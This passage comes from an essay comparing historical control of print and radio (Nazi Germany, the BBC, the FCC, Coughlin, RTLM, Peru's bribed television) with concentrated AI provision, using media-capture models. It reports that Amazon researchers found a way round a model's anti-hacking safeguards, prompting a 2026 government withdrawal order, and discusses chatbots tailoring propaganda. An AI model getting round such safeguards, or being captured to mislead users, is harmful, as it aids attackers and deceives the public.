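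Licensing would probably not have stopped the manuals. Heinrich Kramer, the main author of the *Malleus*, printed a papal bull against witchcraft at the front, and some editions also carried an imperial decree and the approval of Cologne's theologians. The bull was older than the book, so the pope hadn't endorsed the text, and some historians doubt that the Cologne approval was entirely genuine. Still, Kramer expected official support to help him, and a licenser checking for heresy would have found a book presented as an attack on it. The manuals also did harm because judges and clergy used them, and a government would have chosen its licensers from the same kind of people.

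Spain offers some support for central control. The Inquisition there, which also censored books, grew sceptical of witchcraft accusations and made executions for witchcraft rare after 1614. But it did this mainly by giving its courts stricter rules of evidence, which a government can do without licensing books.

Elsewhere, censors protected witch-hunters from criticism. In the 1590s the Catholic priest Cornelius Loos tried to publish a book in Cologne against witch trials. Church authorities confiscated it, imprisoned him and made him recant.

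## What central control of radio achieved

England's licensers had to search for presses that printers could hide and move. A radio station reveals its location whenever it broadcasts. By the late 1920s, governments in Germany, Britain and the United States all decided who could broadcast, though in different ways, and in Germany that control later passed from one set of rulers to their enemies. Economists can also estimate radio's effects better than those of early printing, because they can calculate which places a signal reached.

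### German radio before and after Hitler took office

The German postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924. A 1926 regulation banned political content, so for three years listeners heard concerts, plays, lectures and the weather. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against paying war reparations, and the government used the radio to oppose it. From then on, stations carried political news and speeches that favoured the government and democracy. In the 1930 election campaign, every major party except the Nazis and the Communists got airtime. When Hitler ran for president in 1932, only his opponent, President Hindenburg, could campaign on the radio.

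The government relaxed the ban once, in the summer of 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen wanted closer ties with the Nazis and let them speak on the radio three times. By the November election he had given up on closer ties, and the Nazis got no airtime. In the meantime his government had put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to broadcast a daily "Government Hour".

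Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of this system along with the police. He had never spoken on the radio before. In the five weeks before the March election he spoke 16 times, and Nazi officials appeared 28 times in all, compared with four in the previous ten years.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to measure what difference control of the radio made. They calculated the strength of the signal in more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between, and used radio subscriptions to work out how signal strength translated into listeners. Then they compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with stronger and weaker reception. In simplified form, their main equation is

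Nazi vote share = b × slant × radio exposure + lasting differences between districts + nationwide changes + local conditions

Slant is 0 for the apolitical radio of 1928, −1 for the pro-government radio of 1929 to 1932, and +1 for Nazi radio. If control of the content matters, b should be positive, meaning that radio reduces the Nazi vote while the party's opponents run it and increases the vote once the Nazis do. Adena and colleagues found this pattern.

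In September 1930, each extra percentage point of households predicted to have a radio subscription lowered the Nazi vote by an estimated 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted subscription rate of 18.8 percent, so by this estimate pro-government radio reduced the Nazi vote by about 4.1 points. Without it, the party would have won 22.3 percent instead of 18.2, close behind the Social Democrats, who came first with 24.5. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi radio, the party won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 percent without the broadcasts. The difference is about a quarter of what the party had gained since November. Hitler's Nationalist allies won roughly 8 percent, so the broadcasts may have given his coalition its narrow majority.

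Transmitters stood near big cities, where people voted differently anyway, so the comparison could be misleading. Adena and colleagues controlled for population, distance from cities, unemployment, religion and earlier votes, and found that reception made no significant difference to the vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. They also repeated the analysis with each district's signal held at its level in a single year, and the effect still switched from negative to positive between 1930 and 1933. A fixed difference between places with good and poor reception can't easily explain that switch.

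The estimates of a Germany without radio are less certain, because they apply differences between districts to the whole country. Besides broadcasting, the Nazis in early 1933 also arrested Communist leaders, attacked Social Democratic meetings and restricted the press. Some historians think that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, boasted so much about his work that later writers overestimated it. The estimates partly support this view, since they suggest that the Nazis would have been by far the largest party in 1933 even without radio.

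Radio seems to have been more persuasive against the Nazis than for them. Assuming four listeners for each subscription, Adena and colleagues estimated that it persuaded 36.8 percent of its audience not to vote for extremists in 1930, but only 9.8 percent to vote for the Nazis in 1933. They warn against reading too much into this gap. The Nazi campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Putting people off a party is also generally easier than winning them over.

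Supporters of concentrated control can fairly cite the years before 1933, when a few officials kept extremists off a powerful medium and fewer people voted for them. Open access would presumably have given the Nazis their own stations by 1930. Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech can help to protect a young democracy. But the protection depended on democrats staying in office. Once in power, the Nazis undid the effect of four years of pro-government radio in five weeks.

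More independent stations wouldn't have saved German democracy from a government willing to imprison their owners. The Nazis had closed every independent newspaper by the summer of 1933. But that took them months, while they took control of radio almost at once. The last election with any real competition took place after they controlled radio but before they had closed all the independent newspapers.

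### Denunciations, and listeners who turned against the message

After 1933, election results no longer showed what Germans thought, so Adena and colleagues looked for other evidence. They counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, a period when most cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a non-Jewish neighbour. They also counted the antisemitic letters sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Cities where the radio signal in 1937 was one standard deviation stronger, roughly the typical difference between a city and the average, had 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. The average city had 11.7 deportations, so this increase amounts to two or three more people per city.

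The effect varied greatly with local attitudes. Adena and colleagues used the massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. Nazi radio had about three times its average effect in cities where massacres had happened. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, the same increase in signal strength was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

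Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the broadcasts were false became more suspicious of the regime, and some may have become more willing to hide Jews. If antisemites had only learned from the radio that nobody would punish them, other people would have had no reason to denounce fewer neighbours, so at least part of the radio's effect seems to have been on what people believed.

A massacre six centuries earlier is an odd measure of opinion in 1937. The 1924 vote for an antisemitic party is a more recent one, and it confirms that the broadcasts worked better where prejudice was stronger. The backfire doesn't appear with this measure, so that finding should be treated with more caution.

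### Reith's monopoly and the people it kept off the air

Britain's radio monopoly began partly as an administrative convenience. The Post Office licensed transmitters, and in 1921 its representative said that if he gave the Marconi Company permission to broadcast, half a dozen other firms could demand the same. The next year, radio manufacturers formed a single British Broadcasting Company. A public corporation replaced it in 1927.

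John Reith, who ran both, gave the monopoly a moral purpose. *British Broadcasting* (Coase, 1950) reports that he told a government committee that central control saved money and prevented interference between stations. But he thought it was above all "essential ethically", because only a single controller could maintain the same standards throughout the country. He wanted to bring the best of human knowledge and achievement into as many homes as possible. When people complained that he gave listeners what he thought they needed, he replied that "few know what they want, and very few what they need".

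Reith also believed broadcasting should not support "the doctrines of revolution". In the mid-1930s the BBC planned talks by the fascist leader Oswald Mosley and the Communist Harry Pollitt, but dropped them after the Foreign Office objected. Supporters of central control might well approve of keeping Mosley off the air.

In the years before the Second World War, the BBC refused to let Winston Churchill warn the country on air about the policy of appeasing Hitler. Ian Fraser, who had been a BBC governor during that period, confirmed this in Parliament in 1946. He said the BBC had taken advice on which politicians should speak from the party whips, who enforce discipline among members of Parliament. Churchill was out of favour with his own party's whips. Fraser called the decision "very wrong" but added that things had looked different at the time.

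Respectable people who believed in impartiality silenced Britain's best-known critic of appeasement because they depended on party officials to tell them who mattered. This required no change of government like Germany's. Frederick Ogilvie, the BBC's director-general from 1938 to 1942, thought governments liked the arrangement because the BBC looked independent but they could control it whenever they wished. He argued in 1946 that only governments would lose if the monopoly ended.

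### Coase's critique of 1950 and the arrival of ITV

One argument for the monopoly came from the Post Office, which said that a single authority had to assign wavelengths to prevent interference. Britain had only twelve long and medium wavelengths in 1946. Coase agreed that somebody had to assign them, but pointed out that running transmitters and making programmes were separate jobs, so one authority could assign the wavelengths while several organisations made the programmes.

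The government and *The Times* also worried about money and efficiency. Many people assumed competition would require advertising, but several broadcasters could share the income from radio licences. *The Times* objected that this would produce several weak organisations instead of one strong one. Coase replied that each would also have less to pay for, and that nobody proposed merging Britain's universities so that they could share a larger budget.

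He took Reith's moral argument most seriously and disliked it most. He wrote that justifying a monopoly on the ground that people shouldn't be able to choose inferior programmes required "a totalitarian philosophy or at any rate something verging on it". He also didn't believe that a monopoly would be impartial, because somebody still had to decide which subjects and speakers were important. Several broadcasters would each have their own bias, but he thought a single organisation's bias would be "more dangerous because it may not be easy to discover".

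The same problem arises with a chatbot that most people use and few people compare with others. Coase quotes a critic, the political scientist William Robson, who accepted that the BBC wasn't illiberal but asked whether anybody would make the *Manchester Guardian*, a newspaper with a reputation for fairness, the only daily paper in the country. His question also applies to people who admire the leaders of a particular AI company.

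Because nobody had properly studied the alternatives, Coase didn't conclude that Britain should abolish the monopoly. In 1951 an official inquiry under William Beveridge recommended keeping the monopoly, though one member, the Conservative politician Selwyn Lloyd, dissented. A Conservative government then ended it in television. Reith, by then in the House of Lords, compared the plan to introducing smallpox and the Black Death.

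ITV went on the air in September 1955. A public authority owned its transmitters and hired private companies to make the programmes, so Britain separated the jobs that Coase had distinguished. The companies sold advertising but had to be impartial on political controversies. The British public therefore got a second source of television news without America's looser regulation, although two tightly regulated broadcasters offered much less variety than the press. Legal commercial radio did not begin until 1973.

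### Interference in America and the Radio Act of 1927

The United States began much closer to open access. Many of its early radio users were boys and young men with home-made equipment. *Reinventing Universal Broadcasting* (Hargittai, 1998) describes how the *Titanic* disaster of 1912 turned the press and public against them, partly because amateurs had interfered with other signals. The Navy took over the airwaves during the First World War, and by the time large-scale broadcasting began, companies had much more influence than hobbyists. Concern about safety at sea had helped determine who could broadcast to the public on land, much as concern about hacking may now help determine who can run a language model.

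A 1912 law required transmitters to have licences, but it gave the government little power to refuse them. When the Zenith Radio Corporation used a frequency without permission, the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, tried to penalise it, but a court ruled in 1926 that he couldn't. Hoover appealed to the industry to regulate itself, and most stations ignored him. They changed frequency and raised their power, and listeners often heard several stations at once.

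Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to assign frequencies according to the public "convenience, interest, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the work in 1934. Defenders of the system usually argued that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so somebody had to turn some of them away.

In a 1959 article, Coase argued that the scarcity of radio frequencies didn't require the government to allocate them. Almost everything valuable is scarce, including land, steel and newsprint, but people usually buy these things, and the law stops others from taking them. He argued that broadcasters had interfered with one another because nobody owned the frequencies, as farmers would if anyone could plant crops in any field. *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (Fraser Institute, 2023) quotes a passage that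 lists some of the competing users, including the police, taxi firms, oil companies and film producers, and suggests using prices instead of the FCC to allocate frequencies among them.

According to *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003), Coase's article also contains his first statement of what economists now call the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining is cheap, people will trade the rights until they belong to whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first. If a taxi company's radio disturbs a broadcaster, for example, the broadcaster can pay the company to move to another frequency, or the company can pay for the right to stay.

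The idea seemed absurd to many people. When Coase presented it to the FCC, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. The FCC first auctioned frequencies in 1994, for paging services.

Coase showed that preventing interference doesn't require the government to choose the speakers. Selling frequencies, as he proposed, doesn't guarantee a variety of speakers, though. The richest company might outbid everyone else for ten frequencies unless competition law prevented it. In 1927, Congress considered political influence as well as interference. It required any station that let one candidate use its facilities to give rival candidates the same opportunity.

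### Red Lion and the Fairness Doctrine

American stations were mostly private, but regulators gradually gave them public duties. In 1940 the FCC forbade stations to express their own opinions. It later dropped this ban, and by 1949 it had adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover important public questions and reflect opposing views accurately, at their own expense if nobody would sponsor the programme.

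The Supreme Court upheld the policy in a case about a small Pennsylvania station. In November 1964 the station carried a 15-minute programme in which a preacher, Billy James Hargis, attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book against the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had written the book "to smear and destroy" Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered the station to give it to him.

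In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the argument from scarcity. It held that nobody had a constitutional right to one of the few frequencies, so the government could require whoever got one to share it. The Court considered the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount" over those of broadcasters, and said that without such rules station owners could "permit on the air only those with whom they agreed". The opinion also quotes Mill's view that people should hear an argument from somebody who really believes it.

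The broadcasters objected that stations would avoid controversial subjects if covering one might oblige them to give away airtime. The Court called this danger "at best speculative", but said it would reconsider if the rules reduced coverage. It also said the FCC could require stations to cover such subjects, though this is reassuring only if one trusts the FCC.

The objection was more serious than the Court thought. In the 1970s Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported that Democrats had organised fairness complaints in the 1960s to put pressure on right-wing stations, and had helped Cook with his work. A large network could afford to hire lawyers and give away airtime, but a small station might find it cheaper to drop the preacher. Cook's right to answer an attack was still reasonable, but a party in power could use the same rule to make its critics' broadcasts expensive.

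By 1985 the FCC had decided that the Fairness Doctrine discouraged coverage of controversy. It stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into law. The rules on personal attacks and political endorsements remained in force until 2000. A separate law requiring broadcasters to treat candidates equally still applies.

Political talk on radio grew quickly after the Fairness Doctrine ended in 1987. *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) found that news and talk programming expanded, especially on AM radio, which suggests the rule had been holding it back. Rush Limbaugh's conservative programme went national in 1988. But the variety of opinion didn't grow as fast as the amount of talk. In 2007 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, examined 257 news and talk stations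 belonging to the five largest commercial owners, and classified 91 percent of their weekday political talk as conservative.

The end of the doctrine doesn't explain all of this. Music listeners were moving to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites made national programmes cheap. In 1996 Congress also removed the national limit on how many radio stations a company could own. It's therefore hard to say how much balance the Fairness Doctrine would have preserved, but the growth of talk after 1987 is good evidence that it had discouraged talk programmes.

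### Father Coughlin

Under the less centralised American system, Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, reached tens of millions of radio listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first but had turned against him by the 1936 election. Later in the decade he broadcast antisemitic propaganda and defended Nazi Germany.

Tianyi Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated Father Charles Coughlin's influence by comparing counties where the terrain happened to make reception of his radio programme better or worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points, and by more in counties with more Catholics. Places with more exposure in the late 1930s were also more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds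 during the Second World War.

Wang checked the result by using Coughlin's change of mind about Roosevelt, much as Adena and colleagues used the change in German radio. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects Coughlin's listeners living in places that already disliked Roosevelt. But we can't tell from county figures which voters changed their minds, and local priests or newspapers may have spread Coughlin's message to people who never heard him. Coughlin also did not decide the election. Roosevelt won more than 60 percent of the vote, and the candidate Coughlin supported got less than 2 percent.

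Private broadcasters eventually removed Coughlin from the air. CBS stopped carrying him in 1931, but he built his own network by buying time on independent stations. In November 1938, days after Kristallnacht, the Nazis' nationwide attack on Jews, he blamed Jews for provoking persecution. The New York station WMCA and a few others then refused to carry him without seeing his scripts first. In October 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code against selling airtime for controversial opinions. Stations dropped him as their contracts ran out, and his regular broadcasts ended in 1940.

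Independent stations were therefore slower to stop Coughlin than a central controller would have been. A single official could have taken him off the air in 1931 or 1938, but could also have kept him on. The industry eventually restricted the sale of airtime for controversial subjects in general, a crude rule that some stations also used to refuse labour unions. After the car workers' union complained about a station in Ohio, the FCC decided in 1945 that stations had a duty to cover public controversies.

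### RTLM in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the most notorious example of radio incitement, began broadcasting in Rwanda in 1993. It was privately owned but not independent, because its shareholders included close associates of the country's president. The government owned the other main station. In the genocide of 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, and RTLM's presenters urged listeners to take part.

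In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott again used the landscape to measure the effect of radio. Because of Rwanda's steep hills, one village could receive RTLM while a similar village nearby couldn't. He compared reception in each village with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence there. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the participation in the violence, to the station. The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Militias that gained recruits in villages with reception could apparently draw in men from villages without it.

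The study measures where people could hear RTLM, not who listened, and the prosecutions may not reflect the violence equally well everywhere. The political scientist Scott Straus (2007), in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, had already argued that radio wasn't a primary cause of the genocide. He examined the station's reach and what it broadcast and when, and he interviewed perpetrators, who mostly said other people had recruited them face to face. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because even if RTLM accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, which was tens of thousands of people, other causes accounted for the rest.

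RTLM is a poor argument for either open access or more government control, because nobody prevented it from inciting murder, and the people responsible for controlling incitement were allied with those committing it. An independent court or regulator with the power to stop the broadcasts, or a strong rival station, might have helped, but Rwanda had none of these.

### What carries over from radio to AI

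Language models don't interfere with one another the way radio stations on the same frequency do, so the Supreme Court's scarcity argument in *Red Lion* doesn't justify licensing models or requiring them to be balanced. Powerful chips and money are scarce, but so are printing presses, and in 1974 the Court refused to let Florida impose a right of reply on newspapers. Anyone who wants to give AI providers public duties in the United States will need a different argument, perhaps based on how few providers people use.

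Control of AI, like control of radio, can change hands quickly. A new owner or government could change a hosted chatbot's answers as abruptly as the Nazis changed German radio. With a single controller, a government also has only one organisation to pressure, which is part of the economic argument about capture. A downloaded model keeps working as before after its developer changes sides, and radio listeners had nothing like that. The closest thing was foreign stations, and the Nazis prosecuted people for listening to them.

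Radio sent every listener the same message, while chatbots can tell different users different things. Because broadcasts were public, Cook could demand a reply to the attack on him, and historians could count Hitler's 16 speeches. If a chatbot told some of its users that Cook had been fired for lying, he might never find out and so never get to use a right of reply.

Nazi radio also repelled some listeners because it broadcast the same propaganda in tolerant cities as in antisemitic ones. A chatbot that had learned a user's opinions could leave out whatever would make that user suspicious, so a propagandist who controlled it might provoke less of a backlash. But people who get a private answer don't learn from it that their neighbours have heard the same thing. This may make a chatbot less useful than radio for gathering a crowd, unless somebody uses it to write posts that the whole crowd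 will see.

Coughlin lost his audience when stations refused to sell him time. No provider can cut off propagandists who run an open-weight model themselves. But they still need somewhere to publish what it writes, and a social network can turn them away as WMCA did Coughlin.

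## Whether a few providers are easier for governments and owners to capture

The Nazis gained control of German radio almost at once because a government ministry already ran it. The leading AI providers are private companies, so a government that wants to change their answers has to pay, persuade or compel them, while an owner can give instructions. In the best-known economic model of how governments buy the media, a few providers are easier to capture than many, but the model depends on assumptions that fit newspapers better than chatbots.

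### Besley and Prat's model

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) imagine a politician in office who may be good or bad. Voters can't tell which before the next election, but if she is bad, the media may find proof. She can then offer each outlet a benefit in return for silence. Voters re-elect her unless at least one outlet publishes the proof.

The result depends on four quantities:

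- n is the number of outlets.
- a is the audience revenue an outlet would earn if it alone published the story.
- τ (tau) is what the politician has to spend to give an outlet a benefit worth 1.
- r is what re-election is worth to her.

If every outlet published, they would share the audience and each would earn a/n, so one might expect an outlet to keep quiet for that amount. But one truthful report informs all the voters, so the politician gains nothing unless she silences everybody. An outlet that refuses her offer while the others accept would have the story to itself and earn a. It won't accept less than that, which costs her τa. She therefore buys the media when

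n × τ × a ≤ r

Suppose r is 100, a is 10 and τ is 2. Silencing an outlet then costs the incumbent 20. Three outlets cost 60, so she buys them all and is 40 better off. Eight would cost 160, more than the 100 that re-election is worth to her, so she leaves them free. If all eight published, each would earn 1.25 from the story, yet she would have to spend 20 to silence each one. This is why extra outlets protect voters even if they all have the same information and the same politics.

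Silencing the media costs a government more when there are more outlets, when there is more audience revenue to earn (a), and when it is harder to pass benefits to an outlet's owner (τ). That difficulty depends partly on who the owner is. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the cheapest to influence, unless they are governed much like the BBC, and private companies with many shareholders to be the most expensive. Outlets that belong to larger business groups are cheaper to influence than independent ones because a government can reward the rest of the group. Until 2003, for example, the car maker FIAT's group controlled two of Italy's three largest national newspapers, and an Italian government could please it by restricting Asian car imports or building roads. Google is in a similar position because it sells advertising and cloud computing as well as running a chatbot.

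Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers had more than three quarters of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere, and corruption was worse. They call this evidence crude and don't claim that concentration caused the difference. Long rule could easily cause concentration instead, since a ruler who stays for decades has time to close newspapers.

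### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Peru provides unusually good evidence of what it cost to buy silence, because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept records of his bribes. He made recipients sign contracts and secretly filmed many of them taking the money. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare prices.

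Most of the politicians Montesinos bribed got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and senior judges mostly got $5,000 to $10,000. Channel 4, the most-watched television channel, got $1.5 million a month. McMillan and Zoido estimate that he spent less than $300,000 a month on a majority in Congress, about $250,000 on judges and more than $3 million on television.

Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month. In return, he could review its news programmes before they aired, and the channel couldn't mention any candidate for president or Congress without his written approval. He paid a tabloid, *El Tío*, $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article. He supplemented the cash with government advertising and favours in court cases.

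These prices fit Besley and Prat's model fairly well. Any large channel could have exposed Fujimori's government, so each could charge a lot for its silence. But the government had only a few channels to pay, and it had a lot to protect. Prosecutors later estimated that it had embezzled more than $600 million.

Montesinos left one cable channel, Channel N, alone. It had only tens of thousands of viewers because most Peruvians couldn't afford the subscription. In September 2000 it showed a tape of him paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Other tapes followed, and Montesinos and Fujimori fled the country. A single small outlet was enough, as assumed in the model, but only because other media soon covered the scandal and the channel's viewers could see that everyone else was watching it too.

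### Private answers, lies and threats

Besley and Prat assume that one truthful outlet informs everyone. This is reasonable for television, but a truthful chatbot informs only the people who ask it the right question.

Providers are also cheaper to bribe when their answers are private. A newspaper gains readers from an exclusive story, but a chatbot that honestly answers a question about a minister gains few users if nobody can compare its answer with those of its rivals. If honesty were worth only 1 to a provider instead of 10, the politician in the example could silence all eight for 16. She might not need to silence them all, since any that stayed honest would reach only their own users.

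She would still have to deal with other news outlets. A chatbot can't hide a scandal on the front page of every newspaper, so for big stories n should include newspapers and broadcasters as well as AI providers. Capturing chatbots would be more useful for subjects that journalists aren't currently covering. A voter who asks a chatbot how hospital waiting lists have changed under the present government may not look for the answer anywhere else.

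The model also assumes that outlets can print only what they can verify, so a bribed outlet can withhold a story but can't invent one. A chatbot, however, can produce a convincing argument that the proof against the politician is forged. If five of eight providers did this, truthful answers from the other three would no longer settle the matter.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that governments pay for silence and don't threaten anyone. If a government can instead impose a penalty that would cost a provider more than a, the provider obeys without being paid. The government still faces legal fees, political embarrassment and the risk of losing in court, but a law that applies to every provider in the country is about as hard to pass for eight providers as for three. Having more providers in one country therefore protects much less against legal coercion than against bribery. This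 makes independent courts, providers in other countries and copies that people have already downloaded more important.

The number of providers still makes some difference. Officials can pressure companies by telephoning their chief executives, without any law that the public could read or a court could strike down, and this would be easier with three companies than with three hundred.

### When more outlets are cheaper to silence

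Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, changed two of Besley and Prat's assumptions and found that competition can make even bribery easier. In their model, some voters look for political news wherever they can find it, while the rest choose one outlet for its sport or gardening pages and learn about a scandal only if that outlet reports it. Profits also rise faster than readership, as they may when outlets depend on advertising.

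If fewer than half of the voters look for political news, the politician can let some outlets publish and still win, because she needs only half of the electorate to remain ignorant. Those outlets then compete for the readers who want political news, so a silenced outlet has less to gain by publishing and will accept a smaller bribe.

Trombetta and Rossignoli illustrate this with an electorate in which 40 percent look for political news and an outlet's profit is the square of its share of readers. Re-election is worth 1, the profit of an outlet that everybody reads. Their formula gives these costs:

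| Number of outlets | Outlets the politician has to silence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.31 |

With five outlets, the politician has to silence all of them. Each has 12 percent of the readers if it stays silent and would have 52 percent if it alone published, so publishing would raise its profit from 0.0144 to 0.2704. She has to pay each outlet the difference of 0.256, or 1.28 in total, which is more than their silence is worth to her. With six outlets, she can leave one unbribed, since it would inform only half the electorate. If a bribed outlet published anyway, it would have to share the interested readers with the unbribed one. Its share would rise only from 10 to 30 percent, so she has to pay it just 0.08, and the five bribes cost 0.40. In this example, the politician can afford to capture the media when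 there are up to three outlets, can't when there are four or five, and can again when there are six or more.

The result depends on profits rising faster than readership, and nobody has tested it directly. Trombetta and Rossignoli offer some indirect support. In one study they cite, a new competitor reduced existing newspapers' revenue by around 40 percent, and weak outlets in countries such as Bulgaria have depended on government advertising. But they also cite a review that found competition helps reduce capture.

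Chatbots resemble the outlets in this model of media capture because many people use them for homework or programming and would stay even if the political answers got worse. A government could therefore easily capture a hundred small companies hosting open-weight AI if most of them needed its contracts to survive. The capture model doesn't apply to people who run their own copy, because the government would have to pay the users themselves to accept misleading answers.

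### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could make a provider withdraw a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards against hacking and told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else.

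Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it wouldn't specify.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

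Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick hadn't told it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a message every minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models kept working.

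The two sides gave different accounts of what led to the export controls. The Trump adviser David Sacks said Amodei had called the flaw a minor risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company hadn't taken the government's request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic denied that its executives had been hard to reach and said they were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

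Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which people already knew about and other public AI models could also find. It later tested eight other models and reported that all eight could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. But according to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of Lutnick's own department, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

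The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. It was also unclear whether he could treat access to a hosted model as an export, since users never receive the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely wasn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

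In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

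Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he let approved organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and gave access to Anthropic's foreign employees too. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day, after 19 days without it. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

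OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Within two weeks, the government had restricted the newest models from the two largest American companies that provide hosted AI to businesses, using the law in one case and a request in the other.

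None of these reports suggests that officials wanted to change what Fable said about politics, but a provider might make such changes without being asked. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that restoring access might depend on an "attitude fix", so that everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A company that can lose its best product because of its attitude has good reason not to annoy officials in other ways, including through what its chatbot says about them.

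Officials have since spoken openly about this leverage. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow its nominally voluntary procedure for sharing models before release. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

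Permission to sell an AI model has a very low transaction cost (Besley and Prat's τ), because it costs the government almost nothing and is worth billions to the provider. Besley and Prat also consider a politician who rewards friendly outlets with interviews. Having more outlets still protects voters in that case, because an interview is worth less if every outlet gets one. But a provider needs permission to sell its model no matter how many rivals have it, so adding providers under the same government would help much less.

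### Rules about what models say

Governments have also made rules about content. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026), it forbids federal agencies to buy AI models that incorporate ideas such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The stated aim was to keep ideological bias out of AI, but Mitra and colleagues see the order as an attempt to force companies to adopt the administration's own ideology.

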